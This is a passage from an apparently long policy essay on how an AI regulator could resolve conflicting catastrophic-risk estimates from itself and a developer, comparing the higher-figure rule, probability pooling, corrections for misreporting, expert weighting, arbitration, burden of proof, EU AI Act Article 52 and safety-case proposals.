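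A million deaths would be unacceptable, and both parties think the threat is real. The uncertainty condition is only partly met, because the parties have figures, though poor ones. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and warns that unqualified maximin could require regulators to eliminate a harm even when every probability in the range is small. In his example, the probabilities range from 0.02% to 0.05%, and the higher figure equals the regulator's estimate of 5 in 10,000.

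The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. The regulator would have to care little about $1 billion a year, and Sunstein thinks eliminating the worst cases of AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Nobody needs a special principle to justify a precaution that gives up almost nothing. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. But he wants regulators to consider how bad the worst case is and what they would give up to avoid it, which is different from always acting on the higher figure.

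### Precaution in both directions

Refusing a model can be risky too. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing", because every step, including inaction, creates some risk. Suppose the developer believes its model would also help defenders, and that refusing it leaves a 6 in 10,000 yearly chance of an equally deadly attack that the model would have stopped. The regulator thinks there is no such chance. If the regulator applies the higher-figure rule to both options, both exceed the threshold and it can't choose either. If it applies the rule only to the release, it refuses. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's criterion, it allows the release, because the worst expected result of releasing is −$4 billion and the worst of refusing is −$6 billion.

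Defenders of precaution reply that their principles usually apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely so evenly matched. That is probably true of most products. A regulator should still compare the two dangers, keeping in mind that a developer has a motive to exaggerate the danger of refusing its product.

The philosopher Daniel Steel handles the problem by requiring precautions to be proportionate. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution, and regulators should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test. If allowing only verified researchers to ask the model biology questions would bring both risk figures below the threshold, the regulator should require that restriction and allow the release.

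Steel also argues from history. He looked at cases where regulators responded late to early warnings and serious harm followed, and at cases that critics describe as excessive precaution. In many of the cases critics cite, there had been no regulation at all. In most of the others, the measures were limited and easy to reverse, such as the US warning label on products containing saccharin. On the other side, Sunstein points out that writers once recommended maximin for nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and he thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

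Steel's evidence comes from health and the environment, and refusing a frontier model costs far more than printing a label. The evidence is mainly against waiting for proof of harm. A regulator that acts on an estimated risk of 5 in 10,000 isn't waiting for proof, whether or not it reached that estimate by taking the higher figure.

### Why the higher of two honest figures is too high

Suppose the two parties are honest and equally skilled. Measured in orders of magnitude, each figure equals the true value plus a bell-shaped error that averages zero and has standard deviation s. The two errors have correlation r. If the figures on this scale are X and Y, the larger one is their midpoint plus half the distance between them:

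max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The midpoint is right on average, so the bias is half the average distance. The difference X − Y has a variance of 2s²(1 − r). The average size of a bell-shaped quantity centred on zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π), which gives

bias = ½ × s√(2(1 − r)) × √(2/π) = s√((1 − r)/π)

If s is half an order of magnitude and the errors are unrelated, the bias is 0.28 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.9. Applying a threshold of 1 in 10,000 to the higher figure is then, on average, about as strict as applying a threshold of 1 in 19,000 to a single unbiased figure. A regulator could get similar caution by openly lowering the threshold, though it would make slightly different mistakes.

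Correlated errors reduce the bias, to a factor of about 1.2 at a correlation of 0.9. But they also make the second figure less useful as a safeguard, because both figures can be too low if both parties rely on the same flawed test.

The gap in the worked example is much wider than one would expect from these numbers. A factor of fifty is 1.7 orders of magnitude, and two honest parties with unrelated errors of this size would be that far apart less than 2% of the time. A regulator that sees such a gap should suspect that the errors are larger than it assumed or that someone's figure is biased. If gaps that wide were typical of honest parties, s would be about 1.5 and the higher figure would be too high by an average factor of seven.

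This bias is related to the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. With three options of equal value, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. If their values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Two estimates of the same risk have the same true value, so the effect is not weakened in this way.

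Adding estimators makes the problem worse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's results for independent estimates, in which the highest exceeds the truth by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two estimates, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. If s is half an order of magnitude, those are factors of about 1.9, 2.7, 3.3 and 5.9. Under this rule, a regulator that consults ten experts ends up with a more inflated estimate than one that consults two, even though consulting more experts should improve the estimate. Abaluck's panel of AI evaluators would have the same problem if a single high forecast were enough to trigger a pause.

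Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the decision-maker believed beforehand. Ben-Haim asks where those prior probabilities should come from, which is hard to answer for an AI catastrophe.

The upward bias can also offset a downward bias in the developer's estimate. Suppose a developer has four equally risky versions of a model and submits the one with the lowest estimated risk. With the same spread of errors, its honest estimate for that version will be about half an order of magnitude too low on average. An independent estimate from the regulator would not have this bias.

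Some philosophers defend giving pessimistic forecasts extra weight, but critics reply that this will distort people's beliefs over time. A regulator can avoid much of that distortion by recording its best estimate separately from the figure it acts on.

### What the developer gains by shading

All of this assumes an honest developer, but the higher-figure rule gives a developer no reason to be honest. If the regulator's figure is above the threshold, the regulator refuses the release whatever the developer reports. If the regulator's figure is below the threshold, the regulator allows the release only if the developer's figure is below it too. So understating the risk never hurts the developer's chances of release and sometimes improves them.

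Suppose an internal test has convinced the developer that the risk is 3 in 10,000, while the regulator, which hasn't seen the test, estimates 0.5 in 10,000. Reporting the higher figure honestly would stop the release. The developer could get approval by reporting 0.5 in 10,000 instead, at an expected net loss to society of $2 billion if its private estimate is right. The developer therefore has the most reason to withhold its estimate when a second figure would be most useful.

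Acting on the higher figure produces inflated risk estimates when developers are honest. If dishonest developers always report less than the regulator does, the higher figure is always the regulator's, so the upward bias disappears but their knowledge goes unused. The rule therefore doesn't have both faults at full strength at the same time.

Another argument for the rule is that it limits what a developer can gain by shading its estimate. The developer in the worked example could report one in a billion and the regulator would still act on 5 in 10,000. If the developer's figure could lower the one the regulator acts on, a lower report might be enough to win clearance. Similarly, banking regulators don't let a bank's own risk model lower its capital requirement below a set share of the standard calculation.

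The limit is only as reliable as the regulator's own estimate, which would often depend on the developer's private data. METR, for example, used Anthropic's private data to calculate its figure of 1.97 for Anthropic's research speed-up. A developer that shared only its reassuring test results could lower both the regulator's estimate and its own.

A developer can't get a release approved on its own risk estimate, so it has to change a worried regulator's mind. It might pay for tougher tests of its filters, which would be useful, or it might lobby. If the regulator is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 100,000, refusing the release costs $0.9 billion a year for as long as the regulator's estimate stays above the threshold.

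## Should the regulator combine the figures?

A regulator that acts on the higher figure ignores the lower one. It could use both by pooling them, which means combining the probabilities into one with a fixed formula. Both standard formulas are averages, but they lead to opposite decisions in the worked example.

The linear pool is an ordinary weighted average. If R is the regulator's figure, D is the developer's and w is the weight on the regulator's figure, then

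linear pool = wR + (1 − w)D

In the logarithmic pool, the weights become exponents. For small risks it is very close to a weighted geometric mean:

logarithmic pool ≈ R^w × D^(1 − w)

The exact version rescales the result so that the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to one, which changes the answer here by about 0.02%.

With equal weights, the linear pool of 5 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 is about 2.6 in 10,000, so the release fails. The logarithmic pool is about 0.7 in 10,000, so it passes. The linear pool exceeds the threshold when the regulator's figure gets more than 18% of the weight, and the logarithmic pool only when it gets more than 59%.

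The 18% matches the earlier cut-off for refusing, which assumed that one of the two figures was exactly right. Under that assumption, the linear pool gives the overall chance of catastrophe, because it weights each figure by its probability of being right. It therefore suits a dispute that depends on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the filters will hold. If both parties tried to measure the same quantity and each missed by some unknown factor, the truth is more likely to lie between their figures, and the logarithmic pool makes more sense.

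### What each formula preserves

Statisticians often compare pooling formulas by listing the properties a good one should have and working out which formulas have them. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the early work, and *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains the main results.

If there are at least three possible outcomes, the linear pool, which is a weighted average of the figures, is the only method of combining them with both of these properties. When everyone gives the same figures, the pooled figures are the same too. The pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people gave that event, so nobody can change it by redrawing the list of events.

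The logarithmic pool lacks the second property. Suppose an attack could happen by two routes. The developer puts the risk from each route at 0.05 in 10,000, while the regulator puts the first at 4.9 in 10,000 and the second at 0.1 in 10,000. Their totals are the same as before, but pooling each route separately and adding the results gives 0.57 in 10,000 instead of 0.71. For small risks, splitting a harm into categories can lower the logarithmic total but can't raise it, so a developer would have a reason to ask for a long list of narrowly defined harms.

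The logarithmic pool does preserve external Bayesianity, which means that when everyone sees new evidence, the result is the same whether the parties revise their figures before pooling or the regulator revises the pooled figure afterwards. The linear pool can give two different results. Suppose the regulator puts the chance that users will defeat the filters at 10%, and the developer puts it at 0.1%. Testers then find a weakness that they would be nine times as likely to find if users will defeat the filters as if they won't. If the parties revise their figures first, they reach 50% and 0.9%, and the linear pool gives 25%. If the regulator pools the original figures first and then revises the result, it gets 32%. The logarithmic pool gives about 9% in either order.

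Under the linear pool, a developer that already knew about the weakness would benefit from disclosing it before the pooling rather than after. The regulator can remove this advantage by updating the weights. The discovery was more likely on the regulator's view than on the developer's, so if the two views started with equal weights, the regulator's should now have 64%. With that weight, the combined estimate is 32% whether the developer discloses before or after the pooling.

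A linear pool gives the same result however people divide up events, and a logarithmic pool gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that no formula can have both properties. It also reports Genest and Zidek's objection that a pooled figure isn't any one person's belief and so needn't behave like one. That is reasonable for a committee summarising its members' opinions, but less reassuring for a regulator that must act on the figure while a developer looks for ways to move it.

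Dietrich and List conclude that the linear pool can be justified as a fair way to represent everyone's opinion, but not as the best way to use their information. Fairness matters when a committee votes on its own report. A developer should have a chance to argue its case, but it has no obvious claim to half the say in how dangerous its product is judged to be.

The choice of pool also depends on how the regulator scores forecasts. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), match pooling formulas to scoring rules. They pair the linear pool with the Brier score, which Abaluck would use to test AI forecasters, and the logarithmic pool with a score based on the logarithm of the probability.

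### When the parties know different things

Either pooling method gives a result between the two figures. An in-between figure makes sense if both parties have seen the same evidence and interpret it differently, but it can be badly wrong if they have seen different evidence. Dietrich and List recommend a third method, multiplicative pooling, for that case.

Suppose both parties started from a shared figure S, and then each learned something the other doesn't know. The developer's evidence multiplied the risk by D/S and the regulator's multiplied it by R/S. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and the risks are small, the figure that takes account of both is

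S × (D/S) × (R/S) = DR/S

If both parties in the example started from an estimate of 1 in 10,000, the combined figure is 0.5 in 10,000 and the model passes. If they both started from 1 in 100,000, the developer's evidence left its estimate unchanged, the regulator's evidence raised its estimate fiftyfold, and the combined figure is 5 in 10,000.

Two figures below the threshold can combine into one above it. If both parties started from 0.1 in 10,000 and separate evidence led each to 0.9 in 10,000, the combined figure would be 8.1 in 10,000. A regulator using either average or the higher-figure rule would allow the release.

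This situation could easily come up in AI regulation, since a developer knows more about its model and a government knows more about potential attackers. But it would be hard to agree on a starting figure, and the evidence will overlap if the regulator relies on the developer's tests. The parties would usually do better to show each other their evidence and revise their figures before anyone pools them.

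Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that a related adjustment, pushing the average of forecasters' odds further from 50%, made tournament forecasts on geopolitical questions more accurate. A regulator shouldn't copy this for rare catastrophes, because the adjustment treats 50% as the starting point, and nobody starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that a model will cause a million deaths. Raising the pooled odds in the example to the power of 1.5, for instance, would turn 0.7 in 10,000 into about 1 in 1.7 million.

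### What shading does to a pool

Pooling the figures sometimes lets a developer win approval by reporting a lower risk than a worried regulator does. The higher-figure rule prevents this. The table keeps the regulator's figure at 5 in 10,000 and gives both parties equal weight.

| Developer's report | Linear pool (in 10,000) | Logarithmic pool (in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 4.00, refuse | 3.87, refuse |
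| 1 in 100,000 | 2.55, refuse | 0.71, allow |
| 1 in a million | 2.51, refuse | 0.22, allow |
| 1 in a billion | 2.50, refuse | 0.007, allow |

With equal weights, the linear pool can't fall below half the regulator's figure. If the regulator's figure is above 2 in 10,000, the model will be rejected however much the developer shades its report. If it is below 2 in 10,000, the developer can get the model approved by reporting a figure close enough to zero. So if developers shade heavily, the linear pool has about the same effect as using the regulator's figure alone with a threshold twice as high.

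The logarithmic pool has no such floor. Even if the regulator put the risk at 1%, a developer could bring the pooled risk down to the threshold by reporting 1 in a million. A report of zero would make the pooled risk zero, which is why Dietrich and List define the formula only for probabilities above zero. The regulator could set a minimum for reported figures, but developers that wanted approval would then tend to report that minimum.

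Regulators can misreport too. For years, Chile set the charges of electricity distribution companies using a linear pool that gave the regulator's cost study a weight of two-thirds and the companies' study one-third. PUC-CNE's *Diagnóstico de la regulación del sector de distribución eléctrica en Chile* (2017), which came out of workshops run by the regulator and a university, concluded that the weighting itself gave the two sides divergent incentives. With those weights, the companies must add two pesos to their estimate to cancel each peso the regulator takes off its own.

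Chile reformed the process with Ministerio de Energía's *Ley 21194* (2019). The regulator, CNE (2026), describes a round with one study. CNE revised and corrected the study's results, then gave the companies and registered members of the public twenty days to comment. Electricity costs are much easier to check than the risk of an AI catastrophe, so if anything the temptation to misreport would be greater in AI.

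### The developer as an interested witness

Neither formula accounts for what the person reporting a figure stands to gain. Morris (1974) began a different approach in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, and *Combining Expert Judgments* extended it to experts who disagree. In this approach, the decision-maker treats an expert's probability as evidence and asks how likely the expert would have been to report it if the risk were high, and how likely if the risk were low.

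Suppose the risk is either 1 in 100,000 or 5 in 10,000, and the regulator thinks these are equally likely before it hears from the developer. An honest, competent developer might report the lower figure 95% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. After such a report, the probability of the higher risk falls to about 10%. That is below the 18% cut-off, so the regulator should allow the release. A developer that shades its estimates might report the lower figure just as often when it is true, but 80% of the time when it is false. After the same report from this developer, the probability of the higher risk is about 46%, which is above the cut-off, so the regulator should refuse.

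The same idea works when the risk could take any value. Let x_R and x_D be the regulator's and developer's figures in orders of magnitude (their base-10 logarithms), with bell-shaped errors whose standard deviations are s_R and s_D and whose correlation is r. If the developer's figures are too low by an average of b, the regulator should add b to the developer's figure before averaging:

combined figure = w x_R + (1 − w)(x_D + b)

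The combined figure has the smallest expected squared error when

w = (s_D² − r s_D s_R) / (s_D² + s_R² − 2r s_D s_R)

If the two parties' errors are equally large, this gives them equal weights whatever the correlation. Suppose the regulator thinks the developer's figures are half an order of magnitude too low. Correcting for this raises the developer's figure from 1 in 100,000 to about 3.2 in 100,000. The combined figure then rises from 0.7 to about 1.3 in 10,000, and the release fails. Any correction of more than a factor of two would make it fail, so the release passes under the logarithmic pool only if the regulator has very little suspicion of the developer's figure.

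It is hard to know how much to correct the developer's figure. Anthropic's 2026 risk report offers some evidence about the direction of the bias, since its public wording on research speed-up sounded more definite than the company's private estimate, but one example can't establish an average bias. A developer that knows its figure will be corrected can skew it further to cancel the correction. The regulator may also need to correct its own figure downwards, because the public is more likely to blame it for a disaster than for the loss of a useful product.

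Unequal errors make the formula much more sensitive to the correlation between them. If the developer's typical error is one order of magnitude, the regulator's is half that and the errors are unrelated, the regulator's figure gets 80% of the weight. At a correlation of 0.5, it gets all the weight. At 0.8, its weight is 133% and the developer's is −33%. Without any correction for shading, the combined figure is then about 18 in 10,000, which is higher than either party's estimate. This follows from the assumptions, although it seems absurd. The developer tends to make larger errors in the same direction as the regulator, so a developer's figure far below the regulator's suggests that both are too low.

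Clemen (1987) also found in *Combining Overlapping Information* that shared information can affect a combined estimate in surprising ways. Robert Winkler warns in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* that the combined result is quite sensitive to dependence between the sources. Nobody can yet measure the correlation between two estimates of catastrophic AI risk very precisely, so a regulator should be wary of any weights that depend on it.

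Correlated errors also limit how much extra estimates can add. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If n sources are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have correlation r, they are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent sources. Two figures whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.33 independent figures. Ten AI evaluators with a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible if developers trained them on similar data, are worth about 1.2 independent evaluators, and adding more could never raise that above 1.25.

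### Two agencies and two earthquake studies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar conflict over the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had estimated the hazard for the commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities fund, had produced its own estimates. At many sites the two studies differed significantly about the rarest and strongest shaking.

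The commission's staff did not pool the two studies' estimates. In the commission's 1991 *Procedural and Submittal Guidance for the Individual Plant Examination of External Events*, Chen, Chokshi and colleagues preferred that plant owners run their analysis twice, once with each study's mean estimate, but allowed a single run if it used the higher mean. In the first two plants analysed, the choice of study made a large difference to the estimated risk but almost none to the ranking of the most important accident sequences. Since the aim was to find weak points in plants, the staff could leave the dispute over the numbers unresolved. An AI regulator could likewise check whether both figures point to the same safeguards, but it would still have to decide whether to allow the release.

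The Department of Energy (DOE 1992) instead recommended the median estimates from both studies, leaving out one Livermore expert's model of how shaking weakens with distance. Its working group rejected using the means as a single hazard curve, partly because work at the Savannah River nuclear site had shown that the Livermore mean depended heavily on the highest tenth or so of the estimates. Medians are steadier, but they give little weight to the high estimates, which may account for most of the expected loss. DOE last amended this guidance as *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1996) and has since cancelled it.

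The two agencies and the utilities' institute later jointly sponsored *Recommendations for PSHA*, in which Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues give guidance on using experts in earthquake studies. Its aim was for a study to represent the range of views across the expert community. A regulator that has only its own figure and the developer's can't represent a community's views, and would do better to find out which party is usually more accurate.

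### Weights from a track record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of weighting experts by performance. Each expert first answers seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. The analyst then gives each expert two scores. The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated probabilities, and the information score is higher for narrower ranges. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight in a linear pool, and experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight.

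In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. Reusing those questions isn't a fair test, so they also held some back, and performance weights still did better in 26 studies. Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage on held-out questions in an earlier group of studies. *Combining forecasts*, his 1989 review of more than 200 publications, concluded that combining forecasts improves accuracy substantially and that simple methods often work about as well as complex ones. The evidence now seems to modestly favour performance weights where good seed questions exist.

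AI catastrophes are too rare to provide a track record, but the developer and regulator could forecast the steps that lead to one, some of which are easy to test. If the developer expects 20% of serious attempts to break its filters to succeed and the regulator expects 44%, the results of fewer than twenty independent attempts would typically favour the more accurate forecast by ten to one. The same ratio between their forecasts at each of five steps would account for the fiftyfold gap in the example.

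Seed questions could cover how long testers will need to get past the filters, how much the model helps novices in a controlled trial, or how many serious misuse cases will be discovered within three months of release. Ten questions would be enough to detect severe overconfidence, since a well-calibrated estimator's 90% ranges would miss four or more of the answers only about 1% of the time.

A good score on these questions shows that a developer can estimate accurately, but the developer may still understate the one figure that decides a release. The regulator should therefore include questions for which the developer stood to gain from a low answer, such as a forecast of filter failures in an application for release. Errors on those questions would also give the regulator some basis for choosing b. Even then, skill at predicting how filters fail may be weak evidence of skill at predicting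 whether anyone will try to kill a million people, so I expect track records to help most with the technical parts of an estimate.

### Bringing in a third figure

The regulator could ask a third estimator for a figure and act on the median of the three. This amounts to a majority vote, because the median is below the threshold exactly when at least two of the figures are. When the developer's and the regulator's figures are on opposite sides of the threshold, the third figure determines the outcome.

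The economist Hervé Moulin gave the classic argument for medians in 1980. He considered people who each have one preferred outcome and like other outcomes less the further they are from it. He showed that if a rule treats everyone alike, uses only the outcomes people say they prefer, and lets no one gain by misreporting, it must take a median of those reports, sometimes with fixed values included. The higher-figure rule is one of these rules, because the median of two figures and a very high fixed value is the larger of the two.

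Under a median, a developer that reports one in a billion has no more influence than one that reports just under the threshold. But Moulin's result is about what people want, and a developer usually wants approval. It can report a figure below the threshold whatever it believes about the risk. The model then passes if either of the other two figures is below the threshold, so the regulator in effect acts on the lower of the two independent estimates. If their errors are unrelated and typically half an order of magnitude, the lower estimate will be too low by a factor of about 1.9 on average.

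In final-offer arbitration, the third estimator must choose the regulator's figure or the developer's, whichever is closer to its own, and can't choose anything in between. Arbitrators settle baseball salaries and some public employees' pay this way to discourage extreme demands.

For risk figures, the regulator would first have to define "closer". If the third figure is 0.9 in 10,000, it is nine times the developer's figure, while the regulator's is 5.6 times the third. The regulator's figure is therefore closer on a logarithmic scale, so the model fails even though the third estimator puts the risk below the threshold. If the third figure is 2 in 10,000 and the regulator uses ordinary subtraction, the developer's figure is closer, so the model passes at twice the acceptable risk. The cut-offs for the third figure are the two equal-weight pools, 0.7 in 10,000 on the logarithmic scale and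 2.6 in 10,000 with subtraction.

On the logarithmic scale, extreme shading backfires. A developer that reported 1 in a million would lose unless the third figure was below 0.22 in 10,000. If it reported just under the threshold, it would win with any third figure up to about 2.2 in 10,000. That is the developer's best report whether it believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 or 3 in 10,000, so the regulator can't infer the developer's belief from it. The regulator could respond by reporting just above the threshold, and the outcome would then depend only on the third figure.

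Pay disputes work differently because both sides care about every dollar. Even in these disputes, the standard game-theoretic model predicts that the offers won't meet. If both sides have the same bell-shaped uncertainty about what the arbitrator thinks is fair, the model predicts that their offers will be about 2.5 standard deviations apart.

Under either rule, the third estimator often decides the outcome, so it matters who chooses it and where it gets its evidence. METR has the expertise, but it relies on developers for access. If it based its figure on the same internal tests as the developer and the regulator, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

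## Who should have to prove the case?

A regulator with two conflicting figures doesn't have to derive a third from them. It can require one side to prove its case, and rule against that side if it fails. A law that sets a burden of proof has to settle four things:

- who must produce the evidence
- who must persuade the decision-maker
- how strongly the evidence must favour that party, which is the standard of proof
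- what happens if nobody is persuaded, or if time runs out

A law could split the burden of proof by requiring the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, and requiring the regulator to justify a refusal.

American drug law shows why a separate rule should determine whether a company may proceed when the regulator hasn't acted. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period. Congress changed the law in 1962, and companies now have to wait for approval.

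### The same dispute under different burdens

As before, suppose that either the developer's figure of 1 in 100,000 or the regulator's figure of 5 in 10,000 is exactly right, and let q be the probability that the regulator's is right.

| Who must persuade | Standard of proof | Regulator refuses when q is | Result if q is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | More likely than not | 50% or more | Allow |
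| Developer | 82% | Above 18% | Refuse |
| Developer | 95% | Above 5% | Refuse |
| Regulator | More likely than not | Above 50% | Allow |
| Regulator | 95% | 95% or more | Allow |

If the standard is "more likely than not", switching the burden of proof changes the result only when q is exactly 50%. The level of the standard matters far more. Expected costs are lowest when the developer has to prove its case to a probability of 82%, because that matches the 18% cut-off for refusing. At a q of 25%, "more likely than not" would allow the release at an expected cost of $1 billion, when refusing it would cost about $0.7 billion. A 95% standard is too strict on these numbers, because at a q of 10% it would lead to a refusal with an expected cost of about $0.8 billion, when allowing the release would cost $0.4 billion.

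The law must also specify what the party with the burden of proof has to show. At a q of 25%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about 1.3 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. But there is a 75% chance that the true risk is below the threshold. On the same evidence, a regulator would win if it had to show that the overall chance was too high, but lose if it had to show that the true risk was probably too high.

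There will often be too little evidence for anyone to put a number on q. The burden of proof matters most in those cases, because the party that bears it will lose.

### Medicines, pesticides and benzene

US law makes the seller of a medicine or a pesticide prove its case. The FDA must refuse a new drug if the company's tests don't show that it is safe, even if they don't show that it is dangerous. A pesticide maker has to satisfy the Environmental Protection Agency that its product won't have unreasonable adverse effects, and it still has the burden of proof if the agency later wants to take the product off the market.

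For workplace chemicals, the government has the burden of proof. Benzene, found in petrol and solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence about benzene's effects at the old limit. Its policy was to presume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as feasible.

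The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Four justices agreed that OSHA had exceeded its powers by putting the burden on industry. Three of them added that OSHA had to show it was at least more likely than not that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. A fifth justice voted against the limit on other grounds.

The two sides' numbers were similar to those in the worked example. An industry witness estimated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or about 1 in 100,000 per worker per year. OSHA refused to rely on this estimate and cited a study that had found seven extra leukaemia deaths among about 600 workers over 25 years, or about 5 in 10,000 per worker per year. But those workers had breathed more benzene, so the study couldn't establish the risk at 10 parts per million. OSHA's policy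 had put the burden of that gap in the evidence on industry, and the ruling shifted it to OSHA.

The ruling didn't require OSHA to calculate an exact probability or come close to scientific certainty, and it allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. In the lead opinion's examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wasn't significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant. That leaves open the six orders of magnitude between the two risks, and every figure in the worked example falls within that range.

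A case comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the decision a major setback for the agency. But OSHA eventually made the required finding and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

The lead opinion noted that Congress had sometimes shifted the burden to industry for toxic substances, but had not done so here. An American AI regulator that wants developers to prove safety should therefore get that requirement written into a statute, because a court may strike it down if it rests only on the regulator's own policy.

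### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

EU law already places a burden of proof on AI developers, though on a narrower question than whether they may release a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations matches the most advanced models. The Act classifies such a model as posing systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties, such as assessing and reducing that risk.

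The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the wording in force since July 2026. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally doesn't present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The Commission must reject the arguments if they aren't good enough and the provider hasn't demonstrated the absence of systemic risk. The provider therefore has to persuade the Commission with evidence, and the model keeps its classification if the provider fails. The phrase "specific characteristics" seems to refer to the model itself, so a provider whose low risk estimate depends on filters would probably lose even if the filters worked.

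A provider can't delay the extra duties by arguing against them. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the computing threshold, and if it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. A provider that ignores its duties in the meantime risks a fine, which can now be up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

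The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider can then ask for a reassessment, but it must wait six months and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. Only providers of models designated this way, under Article 52(4), have this right, though the Commission's plain-language summary could give the impression that every provider does. A provider whose arguments failed at notification therefore gets no reassessment under Article 52. The designation criteria may also stay vague for a while. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reports that the Commission has made further rules on them a lower priority.

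A provider that loses under Article 52 can still release its model. A wrong classification costs it only the expense of extra duties, which should be far less than the $0.9 billion cost of a false refusal in the worked example, so putting the burden of proof on the provider is easier to justify. The Commission must meet a higher standard to intervene further. Under Article 93, it can request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

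### Proposals to make AI developers prove safety

Some researchers want developers to prove much more than this. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed banning AI development above a certain level of computing power unless the developer provides affirmative evidence of safety. They objected that companies' own scaling policies reverse this burden of proof, because a company following one keeps building larger models until tests reveal a danger.

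*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) added numerical thresholds. A regulator would set an acceptable probability for each category of harm, and the developer would have to show that its activities stayed below it. The evidence could come from the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and from the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. The paper's illustrative threshold for biological weapons is 1 in 100,000, with no time period. If that meant per year, the developer in the worked example would fail on its own figure, which equals the threshold but is not below it.

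Developers would usually present this evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that people should defer to the judgement of a credible AI adviser.

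More recent work has kept the burden of proof on developers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that governments decide how much risk is acceptable and that developers demonstrate they meet the limits. It says this should encourage phased releases. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five companies' safety frameworks and found that none provided for estimating probabilities. They want companies to estimate their total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of. They criticise Anthropic for leaving highly persuasive AI out of its commitments on the grounds that it isn't yet well enough understood. Their criticism is fair if developers bear the burden of proof, because not understanding a danger is no evidence that it is small.

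Critics of safety cases in other industries say they give false assurance, because adequate ones are very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Politicians have been wary too. An early draft of California's SB 1047 would have asked developers for a "positive safety determination". Later drafts dropped the phrase, and the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

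### What a developer loses by staying silent

The burden of proof also affects how much a regulator finds out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses "persuasion games", in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, can withhold information but can't lie. If communication is free and the decision-maker can tell when something is missing, it will assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

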